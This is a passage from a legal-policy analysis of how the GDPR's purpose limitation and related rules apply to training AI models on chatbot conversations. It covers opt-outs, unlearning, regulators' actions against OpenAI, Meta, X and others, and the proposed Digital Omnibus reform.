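The EDPB limited this guidance to training without a legal basis, so it doesn't cover breaches of other rules. This matters for chat logs because a developer with a sound legitimate interest might still train on old conversations for an incompatible purpose. That would breach Article 5(1)(b), and a regulator could order the developer to delete the data, but the three scenarios don't settle whether the finished model is affected. The first two would probably be a fair guide, since users have as much reason to object to an undisclosed purpose as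 to a missing legal basis.

### One chat over 120 days

Suppose the woman in Lyon writes her letter on day 1. On day 30 the developer takes a snapshot, a frozen copy of recent conversations, to train its next model. She turns training off on day 40, and the developer releases the model on day 120.

The effect of her opt-out depends on when training starts. If the developer waits until day 60, it can delete her letter from the snapshot before the letter affects the model. If it starts on day 31, the letter may have changed the weights by the time she opts out, and deleting it will only keep it out of the remaining passes through the data.

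Her switch legally counts as withdrawing consent if the developer relies on consent, and may count as an objection if it relies on legitimate interest. She could also ask for erasure. The table shows what withdrawal, objection and erasure can each affect, assuming the developer has no compelling grounds to refuse an objection.

| Copy | Withdrawing consent | Objecting | Asking for erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
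| Chat history | Unaffected, because it rests on the contract | Unaffected, for the same reason | The developer deletes it if it no longer needs it for the service |
| Snapshot from day 30 | No further training on it; deletion unless another purpose justifies keeping it | No further training on it | Deletion |
| Checkpoints from before day 40 | Earlier training stays lawful; further use is doubtful if they contain her data | The same | Deletion, if they contain her data |
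| Model shipped on day 120 | Consent can't cover running it if it contains her data | The developer must stop using her data in it | Owed in principle if it contains her data, but hard to carry out |

Withdrawal and objection both cover data the developer already holds, including the snapshot. A developer that applied the switch only to chats the user starts after day 40 would therefore give her less protection than the law does.

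The GDPR's response deadlines favor the developer. A company has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex or it has received many. It could therefore answer a request from day 40 around day 130, ten days after the model ships. A user who objects can ask the company to restrict its use of her data while it considers whether its grounds override hers. Few users know this, so a developer that wants its opt-out to work should remove opted-out chats from the snapshot just before training begins.

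Finding the letter is another obstacle if the developer has detached it from her account. Under the GDPR, a company that can show it can't identify a person doesn't have to comply with most of that person's requests, unless they supply information that makes identification possible. She could send the company a distinctive sentence from the letter to search for in the snapshot.

The wording of the purpose also affects whether a user can have her data erased. One ground for erasure is that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, but this will rarely help her if the stated purpose was as broad as developing language models.

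### What retraining and unlearning can deliver

The surest way to remove a letter from a model is to train the model again without it. If the developer used the letter only for fine-tuning, it can go back to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages, which take far less computing than pretraining. If the letter was in the pretraining data, the developer would have to repeat the whole run, which no developer is likely to do for one person. Developers can more realistically promise to leave the letter out of the next model. Even then, some of the letter could reach the new model, because developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones. Barbero and colleagues point out that a model that repeats its training data passes some of it on in this way.

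Machine unlearning is cheaper than retraining. Engineers adjust the finished weights so that the model no longer produces particular information, ideally without damaging its other abilities. The EDPB recommends a reporting channel, which would let a developer reproduce a leak and then consider unlearning. That helps someone who has seen a leak, but the woman in Lyon would have no way of knowing that a stranger in Warsaw had read about her sister.

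The evidence on whether unlearning lasts is mixed. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning brought back information that researchers had tried to remove. In their own tests, their method recovered much less information after explicit unlearning than after ordinary forgetting, but they stress that a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the information is gone. They tested small models with a few thousand known records. A developer removing thousands of letters from a much larger model would face a harder task.

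To check whether a model still retains the letter, the developer needs the text she asked it to delete. It could test first and then delete the text, but it couldn't repeat the test after later fine-tuning. For now, a developer can reliably delete text files and block known passages from its chatbot's replies. It can also make a model less likely to reproduce a letter, but it can't guarantee that the letter has left no trace in the weights.

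### Tying the purpose to the model

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that the law has the wrong focus and should restrict what people may do with a trained model, whether or not the model contains personal data.

Their example is a research group at a public hospital that asks psychiatric patients to share voice recordings and anonymised medical records. The group trains a model that can predict depression or anxiety from speech, taking enough care that the model is anonymous. The patients took part to improve treatment, but the group then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy. The GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. It does apply when the insurer scores a caller, but applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance.

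Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which they collected the training data. Anyone who trains on an anonymised dataset would have to trace it to its source and prove the original purpose. Developers would also have to assess other possible uses of a model, including unintended ones. If any of these were high-risk, they would have to register the model in a public database and get a regulator's permission before publishing its weights.

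The GDPR's purpose rule protects the patients, but this one would also protect the callers, who never gave the hospital any data. It would apply whether or not the model counts as anonymous, so a developer could not escape the purpose limit by reducing memorisation.

The rule fits the hospital's model well because its data came from one place for one purpose. A general-purpose model learns from web pages, books, code and chats that people wrote for many different reasons. Under a strict reading, the developer could use the model only in ways that fit all of those reasons, which would rule out almost every use. Under a loose reading, the developer could state one broad purpose and use the model for almost anything. For example, the wording that CNIL accepts for a language model includes analysing feelings, so an insurer could claim that this covers giving the model transcripts of its calls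 and asking which applicants sounded depressed.

The procedural half of the proposal does better on this test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that a regulator could require hosted access for risky models, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and others use the model through an API. The developer could then refuse access to an insurer, and the regulator would know whom to hold responsible. For a general-purpose model, a registered list of forbidden uses, such as scoring insurance applicants or screening job candidates, would restrict more than any statement of purpose. Developers already publish such lists in their usage policies, but they can change them at any time.

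The proposal could also block useful reuse of a model. A model that detects depression in speech might help doctors notice another illness, but if the patients' data is anonymous, nobody can go back and ask their permission. The case for a new rule depends, too, on how well existing law handles the insurer. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that the AI Act regulates risky uses but not the transfer of a model from one company to another, though they were writing before the final text was public.

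Open models are the hardest to control, because regulators can enforce a rule about purposes against a company that downloads the weights only if they can find that company. Even with such a rule, the woman in Lyon would have no way to get her letter out of the model, but a regulator could at least stop an employer in the EU from using that model to guess which of its staff will need time off to care for a relative.

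## What have regulators enforced so far?

By early December 2026, no EU authority had published a decision finding that an AI developer breached purpose limitation by training on people's data. Regulators have intervened against at least seven companies since 2023. Most of those cases concerned legal basis, transparency, age checks or transfers to China, and several ended in negotiated changes without a ruling. Only one open investigation, into X, is known to cover purpose limitation.

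### Italy against OpenAI

The oldest case began with a software bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats on 20 March 2023. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. On 30 March the Italian regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no legal basis for training, gave out false information about real people, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

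The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order issued less than two weeks later, allowed OpenAI to return if it met nine conditions. Two of them concerned chat logs. OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose consent or legitimate interest instead. If it chose legitimate interest, it had to give users in Italy an easy way to object. OpenAI replied on 28 April that it had chosen legitimate interest and published an opt-out form. The current arrangement for European users of ChatGPT, in which training is on by default but they can opt out, came from that exchange. None of the conditions dealt with purpose as such, though OpenAI's new notice had to contain everything the GDPR requires, including purposes.

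During the investigation, OpenAI told the regulator that its training data came from the public internet, licensed sources, and users and paid trainers. It said that it left out websites with large amounts of personal data and used software to remove personal details at the fine-tuning stage. It also supplied an impact assessment. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the first draft dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante later found that OpenAI could not show it had identified a legal basis for training before the training began.

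The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in that November decision, announced in December, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the two main findings as poor transparency and training without an adequate legal basis. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for not notifying it of the March 2023 breach, for lacking age checks, and for not running an earlier campaign as ordered. Purpose limitation was not among the grounds. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, said it was nearly twenty times the company's revenue in Italy over the period, and appealed.

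The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision on OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was no longer the right authority to take it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had lawfully opened formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition. But under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The Garante argued that this rule covered only continuing breaches, and it had sent the DPC the files on those while keeping the breaches that were already complete. The court found no legal basis for the distinction.

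Having decided that point, the judge did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful. *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), which the law firm WSGR lists among its client highlights, describes the dispute as a set of issues from "ChatGPT's early days". That description fits the bug and the missing age checks, but it fits training on chats by default less well, because that practice continues. The Garante has taken its decision off its website and says the removal is temporary.

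Other national authorities had opened investigations before February 2024, and several were still running when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took over, according to Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. They passed their files to the DPC. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that only Italy reached a final decision, so any EU ruling on the merits would now have to come from the DPC. Canada's regulators, who have no lead-authority rule, found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

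### Replika and DeepSeek

Replika is a companion chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and its users tell it very private things. In February 2023 the Garante banned its American maker, Luka, from processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore undercounts when it reports only one fine and none still standing.

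The Garante opened a separate investigation into the most relevant question, how Luka trained the model behind Replika. It asked which personal data the company had used and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised any of it. Any decision would concern intimate conversations rather than public posts.

The Italian and Berlin data protection authorities have both acted against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, but their final measures did not rest on purpose limitation or address training. In January 2025 the Italian authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected, for what purposes, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In June 2025 Berlin's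 commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the company had not shown that data sent to China got protection equivalent to the EU's, as the GDPR's chapter on international transfers requires.

### Meta and LinkedIn: changes without a ruling

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles most AI products through supervision, a voluntary process separate from its formal inquiries. According to the DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its staff try to identify serious risks before a product launches, while the company can still change the design. Although the process is voluntary, the DPC itself started 57% of its 352 supervisory engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025. It dealt with about 180 AI products between 2021 and 2025, mostly by issuing recommendations, and its list of companies includes DeepSeek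 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

The best-known case is Meta's. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns about legal basis and transparency, according to *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* (2025), a page on Iceland's public services portal, Ísland.is. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause. It called the pause a step backwards for European innovation, and Euronews (2025) reported that it blamed the delay on "regulatory unpredictability". The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024, and Meta submitted new documents in February 2025.

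Meta began training on 27 May 2025, after the Cologne court had refused to stop it. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made in the meantime. Meta notified all users, simplified its objection form and made the form work inside the apps in every European country. It gave people more time and told them how to make old posts private. It also updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output.

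One item on the list does concern purpose. Meta updated its "Compatibility Assessment", its written answer to the Article 6(4) test. The DPC did not describe the document's contents or say whether it found the reasoning convincing.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant. It had also required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. In May 2025 the DPC expected that report in October, but by the time of the annual report it was due on completion of a training run with European data. Several other authorities addressed users directly, and those in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg told them to object if they did not want their posts used. The DPC's statement concerned public posts and did not mention people's questions to Meta's AI assistant, which Meta had also said it would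 use.

In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train generative models on its EU members' data from November. The DPC objected to the plans over transparency, data minimisation, sensitive data and under-18s. LinkedIn then narrowed the types of data it would use and the period they covered, improved its notices, strengthened its measures to exclude members under 18, and added filters for pages and groups likely to contain sensitive material, such as trade union content. The DPC decided not to intervene further for the time being, again without finding the training compliant, and asked for a report within five months of the start of training.

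The reduction in data helps users more than a better notice would, because it protects people who never read notices. Purpose limitation is supposed to have a similar effect, although the DPC obtained the reduction under the principle of data minimisation.

### X and Grok

In 2024 X started using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, under a setting that was on by default. In August Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applied urgently to the Irish High Court, the first time it had used that power. X called the order the DPC sought unwarranted and overbroad, but agreed to suspend its use of EU users' public posts collected between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case ended in September when X made the undertaking permanent, so the High Court never decided whether the training was lawful.

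The campaign group noyb had meanwhile filed complaints against X with several national authorities. In an Italian copy of one complaint, noyb objected mainly that X was using the data of more than 60 million people to develop undefined "artificial intelligence" models without saying what the systems were for. It cited both Article 5(1) and the compatibility test in Article 6(4). noyb's complaints against OpenAI, filed in Austria in 2024 and Norway in 2025, are mainly about accuracy, as they concern false statements that ChatGPT made about people.

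In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of publicly accessible posts to develop Grok. The inquiry includes lawfulness, transparency and "the principle of purpose limitation". By the end of 2025, X had answered several rounds of questions, but the DPC was still gathering information. A finding on purpose limitation would apply directly to posts, not to conversations with Grok, but it could also be relevant to a developer that tells its chatbot users only that it "develops AI models".

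The DPC is also investigating Google. In September 2024 it began to examine whether the company had carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before using Europeans' personal data to develop its PaLM 2 model. That inquiry was not among the four large ones the DPC concluded in 2025.

### Private messages and AI agents

The DPC took its firmest position on training in November 2026, when it asked X to stop training on information about other people that X's agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to POLITICO's reporting in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

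Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extract from users' email and direct messages. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that they had committed not to, and called training on private communications "not compliant with the GDPR" (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). It did not name the companies or say which article such training would breach.

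Purpose limitation would be an obvious ground for enforcement. Someone who emails a friend about a divorce expects the friend to read it, and has no relationship with the company whose AI agent opens the friend's inbox. But the same facts would also defeat a claim of legitimate interest, because the sender could not reasonably expect the company to use the email.

The commitments probably do not cover the letter from Lyon, because the woman typed it into the chatbot herself and the DPC was talking about messages that an agent reaches through a connected account. But the DPC's reasoning closely fits her sister's situation, since it objected partly that third parties are "likely to have no knowledge" that an agent is processing their data. It is hard to see why a diagnosis should be off limits for training in an email but available once somebody repeats it in a prompt. The DPC also told the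 companies that they may train on special category data only in full compliance with the GDPR. That restates the law, but several companies responded by promising not to use such data at all.

### Grounds and outcomes

The table groups ten actions by result. It counts the Italian and Berlin steps against DeepSeek separately, and does the same for the two Irish cases about X's public posts.

| Result | Number | Cases | Grounds or concerns | Purpose limitation |
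|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 2 | OpenAI (annulled), Replika | Legal basis, transparency, age checks; for OpenAI also the data breach and the information campaign | Not a ground |
| Ban or report to app stores | 2 | DeepSeek in Italy and in Berlin | Inadequate answers; transfers to China | Not a ground |
| Commitments without a ruling | 4 | Meta, X (2024), LinkedIn, AI agents | Legal basis, transparency, amount of data, minors, sensitive data, private messages | Meta updated its compatibility assessment |
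| Inquiry with no decision by the end of 2025 | 2 | Google, X (2025) | Impact assessment; lawfulness and transparency | Within the scope of the X inquiry |

### Why rulings on purpose are rare and slow

Some of the delay comes from procedure. In a cross-border case, the DPC has to gather evidence, hear the company and put its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Companies can also sue during the process. In 2018 a Facebook user complained that Meta had refused him some of the data it held about him. The DPC issued its preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta went to court in December to challenge it. An inquiry into the training of a large model is a much bigger job than a complaint about one person's data. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025, and its new cases rose by 45% that year to 16,160.

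A developer without an EU office faces up to 30 national authorities, counting Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Under the Rome judgment, it can move every unfinished case to one of them by opening an establishment there. The rule makes sense because a company could otherwise receive contradictory orders about a single model. But an authority can lose jurisdiction over a case long after starting work on it, as the Garante did more than ten months after its first order against OpenAI, and a court may annul any decision it makes afterwards.

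The Data Protection Commission (DPC) negotiates with developers to avoid this slowness, and it has a reasonable case for doing so. Meta's pause lasted about eleven months and the changes took effect before training started, whereas a fine after training would have left the data in the model. The DPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), submitted to an international assembly of privacy regulators, described the DPC's work as "a blueprint" for dealing with new technologies. But negotiated changes give other developers little guidance. They can tell from the Meta and LinkedIn cases that the DPC wants a working objection form and fewer sensitive posts in the data, but not how precisely they must state the purpose of training, or whether training on old conversations passes the compatibility test.

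Breaches of purpose limitation are harder to prove than most others. A regulator can show that a privacy notice is incomplete by reading it. To show that a company trained on conversations it had collected for another purpose, the regulator has to know which conversations went into which training run, and it depends largely on the company for that information. Even in a formal inquiry, what a company tells the regulator can be wrong. TikTok told the DPC for most of an inquiry that it kept no European users' data on servers in China, then reported in April 2025 that it had found some there. The DPC can ask for more than documents. When it reviewed OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before its European launch in July 2025, it asked for a technical demonstration of the back end. But reconstructing the dataset from a training run that finished months earlier is harder than watching how an agent behaves.

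Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a company responsible for demonstrating that it follows the basic principles. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used this rule against OpenAI when it faulted the company for failing to prove a legal basis. It could also have used the rule to ask for a record of the purpose, dated before training began.

Regulators probably didn't pursue purpose limitation partly because they didn't need it. A company with a vague purpose usually has a weak claim to legitimate interest as well. Both breaches carry the same maximum fine, so adding purpose limitation only gives the company another point to contest on appeal. There is also far more case law on legal basis, much of it from disputes over Meta's advertising. The DPC could therefore end its X inquiry in the same way, by finding that X had no valid basis for training Grok on public posts, without deciding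 whether "AI models" was a specified purpose.

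## Would the proposed reform of the GDPR lift the limit?

The Digital Omnibus would make legitimate interest a safer legal basis for training on conversations. From the drafts so far, it would not exempt AI developers from purpose limitation, but it would give them some new arguments for getting round it. The Commission proposed this package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament is due to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The two institutions must then negotiate a common text, so any provision could still change.

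### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The Commission's proposed Article 88c covers personal data that a company needs "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model. The company could process the data for its legitimate interests "where appropriate", unless the interests of the people concerned outweighed its own or another law explicitly required consent. It would have to apply safeguards, including an "unconditional right to object". The Commission also proposed an exception for sensitive data left in training sets by accident, and a broad definition of scientific research.

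In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS favoured Article 88c if it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). This was a small concession, since the EDPB had accepted in 2024 that developers could rely on legitimate interest. They also supported a common definition of research and asked for clarity about the sensitive data exception, according to IAPP conference slides, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. But they opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

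Many governments were less willing than the regulators to give AI its own article. Cyprus chaired the Council's work in the first half of 2026, and its draft of 15 April dropped Article 88c. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the effect, because developers would have kept the ordinary legitimate interest basis they use today.

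Governments resisted for different reasons. Latvia objected that special rules for AI undermine technological neutrality, the idea that the GDPR should apply in the same way whatever technology a company uses. Its objection appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a set of comments from March. The Cypriot Presidency of the Council wanted to preserve legal certainty and the integrity of the existing framework. It wrote in a note of 11 June that contested issues it had left out "would be more appropriately examined in another legislative context".

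By then a weaker version of Article 88c had returned. Tar and Newman (2026), in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*, reported new wording on AI in a draft of 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, places this wording in recital 33a, part of the explanatory preamble. The recital says AI processing "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", subject to the usual balancing of interests. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark wrote that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI after the removal of Article 88c.

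Ambassadors were due to approve the June text, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association. Ireland took over the presidency in July and put the article back as Article 88bis. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but reached agreement two weeks later, after Ireland had strengthened the text's protection of trade secrets.

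Accounts of Germany's vote conflict. noyb's *AI* (2026), a commentary published two days later, describes the text as passing with Germany's support, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more convincing because it names the dissenting countries and cites government sources for Germany's objections. Germany had also led the call for delay in June. But the objections Rudl lists concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, and Rijo mentions trade secrets. Germany may therefore have voted against the package without objecting to the AI article, which would make noyb partly right. Three countries could not have blocked the text anyway, since a blocking minority needs at least four.

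The table compares the main versions.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Cypriot draft, June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c | Recital 33a only | Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Existing Article 21 right | Article 21 right, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data | Exception for data that remains despite efforts to keep it out | Exception for "incidental and residual" data, excluding data given to an AI system in use | Exception for incidental and residual data |
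| Definition of personal data | Depends on who holds the data | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymisation | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymisation |

### Would AI training become lawful in general?

According to noyb, the Council's text would automatically make it lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", and AI companies' profits would usually take priority over people's rights, including those of people who had never been their customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the same article more narrowly, saying that companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), but that provision's balancing test would still apply. Rudl also reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis, but calls it shaky.

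Cornelißen's reading is better, because a new article that refers companies to Article 6(1)(f) brings that provision's conditions with it. The Council could have added a seventh legal basis that made AI training lawful unconditionally, but it did not.

Under recital 47 of the GDPR, direct marketing already "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", the same phrase that the Cypriot draft used for AI. Yet in 2023 the Court of Justice held that Facebook users' rights outweighed Meta's interest in financing the service through personalised advertising.

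But noyb is probably right that the article would tilt the balance towards developers. Legislators rarely add an article that changes nothing, and courts would look for an effect. The Cologne judges who allowed Meta's training in 2025 had already given weight to the EU's ambition to lead in trustworthy AI, and Article 88bis would give them a much more direct reason to favour AI development. Denmark's complaint also suggests that some governments expected the article to help developers.

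In the first two steps of the present test, a company must show that it has a legitimate interest and that it needs the data. Under the proposed article, developers would hardly ever have to argue about the first step, which they already pass easily. The article would not settle the second, so a regulator could still question whether a developer needs everyone's chats when it could use a sample or ask for volunteers.

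The safeguards in Article 88bis look weak. The Council added references to Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on organisational measures, and noyb points out that both already apply to training. That is mostly true, but Cornelißen reports that the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. People currently have no right to object when a company relies on a contract, as OpenAI does for some analysis of how people use its service, so users would gain a little in such cases.

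Users would have a weaker right to object than under the Commission's version, which would have made the right unconditional and obliged companies to respect every opt-out. Article 21 lets a company ask for reasons and sometimes refuse. Most chatbot companies currently offer more than Article 21 requires, through an opt-out switch in the settings, but they could withdraw it.

### Would a developer still need a specified purpose?

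The public debate about the reform has mostly been about legitimate interest, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f). The proposed Article 88bis deals with that basis. Purpose limitation is a separate requirement under Article 5(1)(b), so a developer would still have to meet it.

The drafts support this reading. The Commission's recital 30, which accompanied Article 88c, required companies to meet "all other requirements and principles" of the GDPR. The Cypriot recital also provided that other provisions of the GDPR "remain unaffected" when a company relies on legitimate interest for AI.

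The treatment of scientific research is even better evidence that the reform would keep the compatibility test for AI developers. In the same package, the legislators wanted to exempt researchers from that test, and recital 29 of the June draft states explicitly that researchers do not have to apply Article 6(4). If the legislators had wanted to exempt AI developers too, they could have used similar wording. Article 8 of the Charter would also limit how far ordinary legislation could relax purpose limitation.

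So a company that promised its users in 2024 not to train on their chats could not start doing so merely because Article 88bis had come into force. Google, Meta and Microsoft would have to test each old store of data against the purposes for which they had collected it, so they could not use everything "with almost no limits", which is what Schrems fears. The letter from Lyon would be easier to use only if the privacy notice already mentioned training when she wrote it.

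Developers could try three ways round this conclusion. The first is to argue that the legislature had approved "developing AI" as a purpose, but this confuses a purpose with an interest. The GDPR has recognised direct marketing as a possible legitimate interest since 2018, yet regulators still list "marketing purposes" among descriptions that are usually too vague. Even so, the proposed article would make the argument more credible, particularly to a national court with little time to read a large file.

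They could also rely on an exception in Article 6(4), under which an EU law can replace the compatibility test. The law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the objectives listed in Article 23, which include important economic interests of the EU. Governments defend the reform as a boost to competitiveness. But under Article 23, such laws should also specify, where relevant, the purposes of the processing, the kinds of data and the safeguards against abuse. An article that covers all AI development, from spam filters to chatbots, does not specify the purposes.

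The third argument concerns people's expectations, which count in both the compatibility test and the balancing of interests. Once a law openly provides for AI training, a company could claim that everyone should expect it. That claim might succeed for conversations started after the law changes, but it should not succeed for earlier ones, because people in 2023 could not have expected what legislators would decide years later.

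Another part of the package could put some data outside the purpose rule altogether. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data would not count as personal under the Council's new article on pseudonymisation when it is held by a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. A chatbot company that sold pseudonymised conversations would still need to pass the compatibility test, but a buyer that could not identify anyone could train any model on them. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in its 2025 judgment on the Banco Popular comments. Such a sale would be hard to arrange, since the contents of chats often reveal who wrote them. If the buyer passed the data to someone who could identify the users, the GDPR would apply again.

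Article 88bis could make purpose limitation more important. Regulators have so far relied mostly on the argument about legal basis. If the reform weakens that argument, the Irish DPC and its counterparts will have more reason to ask what a company told its users and when.

### Sensitive data that slips through

The proposed exception to Article 9 matters at least as much to developers as the article on AI, because on a literal reading of the case law, a few sensitive details that remain after filtering can make a whole set of conversations unlawful to use.

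The June draft would allow sensitive data that ends up in training sets "incidentally and residually", meaning that the company did not want it, did not need it and had tried to keep it out. The draft gives filtering at the collection stage as an example of such an effort. A company that later found such data would have to erase it. If erasure was technically impossible or would mean re-engineering the model, the company would have to stop the data from being used to produce outputs, disclosed to others or processed for other purposes. It would also have to document all this.

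The most important sentence for chatbots is in recital 33, which states that the exception "should not be understood as covering" sensitive data that people provide to an AI system while it is in use. In May, Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* had described the same restriction as one on data collected through "prompts". The woman in Lyon typed her sister's diagnosis into a working chatbot, so the exception would not cover it. A developer might reply that the sentence concerns only answering prompts and not later training, but it describes the data by its source, regardless of how the company later uses it.

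Cornelißen's summary of the October text describes a similar exception for incidental data but does not mention prompts. If the restriction survives, the exception will help developers train on web pages but hardly at all on chat logs, and they will still have to filter out health conversations or obtain explicit consent. If it disappears, a developer that filtered conscientiously could train on chats without the risk that one missed diagnosis would make the whole dataset unlawful to use. That would be sensible for the data the filter missed, but developers would also have much less reason to build a good filter.

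The exception also needs a precise purpose to work, because the June draft rules it out where sensitive data is necessary for the purpose. The man in Porto asked whether his mother could take ibuprofen with warfarin. The health data in his question is necessary if a company wants to test a model's medical knowledge, but incidental if it wants to teach a model to write shorter paragraphs. If the company says only that it is improving its services, nobody can tell whether the health data is necessary or incidental.

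### Easier reuse for research

The law already presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data. The Commission proposed a definition of research that included work applying existing knowledge in novel ways. This would have benefited AI laboratories, since it covers much of product development.

Governments removed the definition of scientific research early. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the change, although the regulators had supported a common definition. The June draft instead lists factors in recital 28, such as a systematic method, ethical standards, verifiability and independence from undue pressure. Research must contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but private companies may conduct it and profit from the results. A company would have to show case by case that its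 work counts as research. This approach is close to the EDPB's draft guidance, so it would still be hard to qualify routine training of a commercial chatbot as research.

Two other changes could help a company that does qualify. Recital 32 confirms that research may serve a legitimate interest. Recital 37 would let a company publish information about the new research use instead of informing people individually, if informing them individually were impossible or took disproportionate effort. This exception is meant for controllers that did not foresee the research and no longer have people's contact details. A chatbot company has its users' email addresses and can put a notice in the app, so it could rarely use the exception for account holders. It could use the exception for the sister in Lyon, whom it cannot contact.

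### Who wants the reform

Industry groups wanted the Commission's version, and wanted it in the articles rather than the recitals. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by technology, medical technology and small business associations, argues that overlapping and contradictory rules create needless costs and hold back innovation. When the Cypriot text was nearly finished, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) urged the Council to take more time so that haste would not harm competitiveness.

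Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that moving the reform into recitals, and asking the EDPB for opinions, gives more power to the regulators whose interpretations had prompted the complaints. That is a fair point, because a company that relied on recital 33a would still have had to wait for a regulator or court to agree. The industry's case for legal certainty is strongest here, but it is weaker on purpose limitation, where a company can make its own purposes certain by stating them.

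Irish ministers presented the Council's position as a way to cut compliance costs while keeping protection high. In its comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Germany instead asked for small firms and low-risk processing to be taken out of the GDPR's scope. That would not exempt the large chatbot companies, because their processing is not low-risk.

Civil society groups mostly oppose the AI article. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems said that everything people had entered into digital systems would become "fair game". His organisation, noyb, argues that large American companies would benefit most, because European firms lack comparable stores of data and the capital to compete. This is plausible for conversations, which are held by the companies that already have the users.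 ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by teachers' unions, objects to the use of pupils' and teachers' data. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) quotes experts who doubt that Ireland, which hosts many of these companies' European headquarters, can be an impartial broker.

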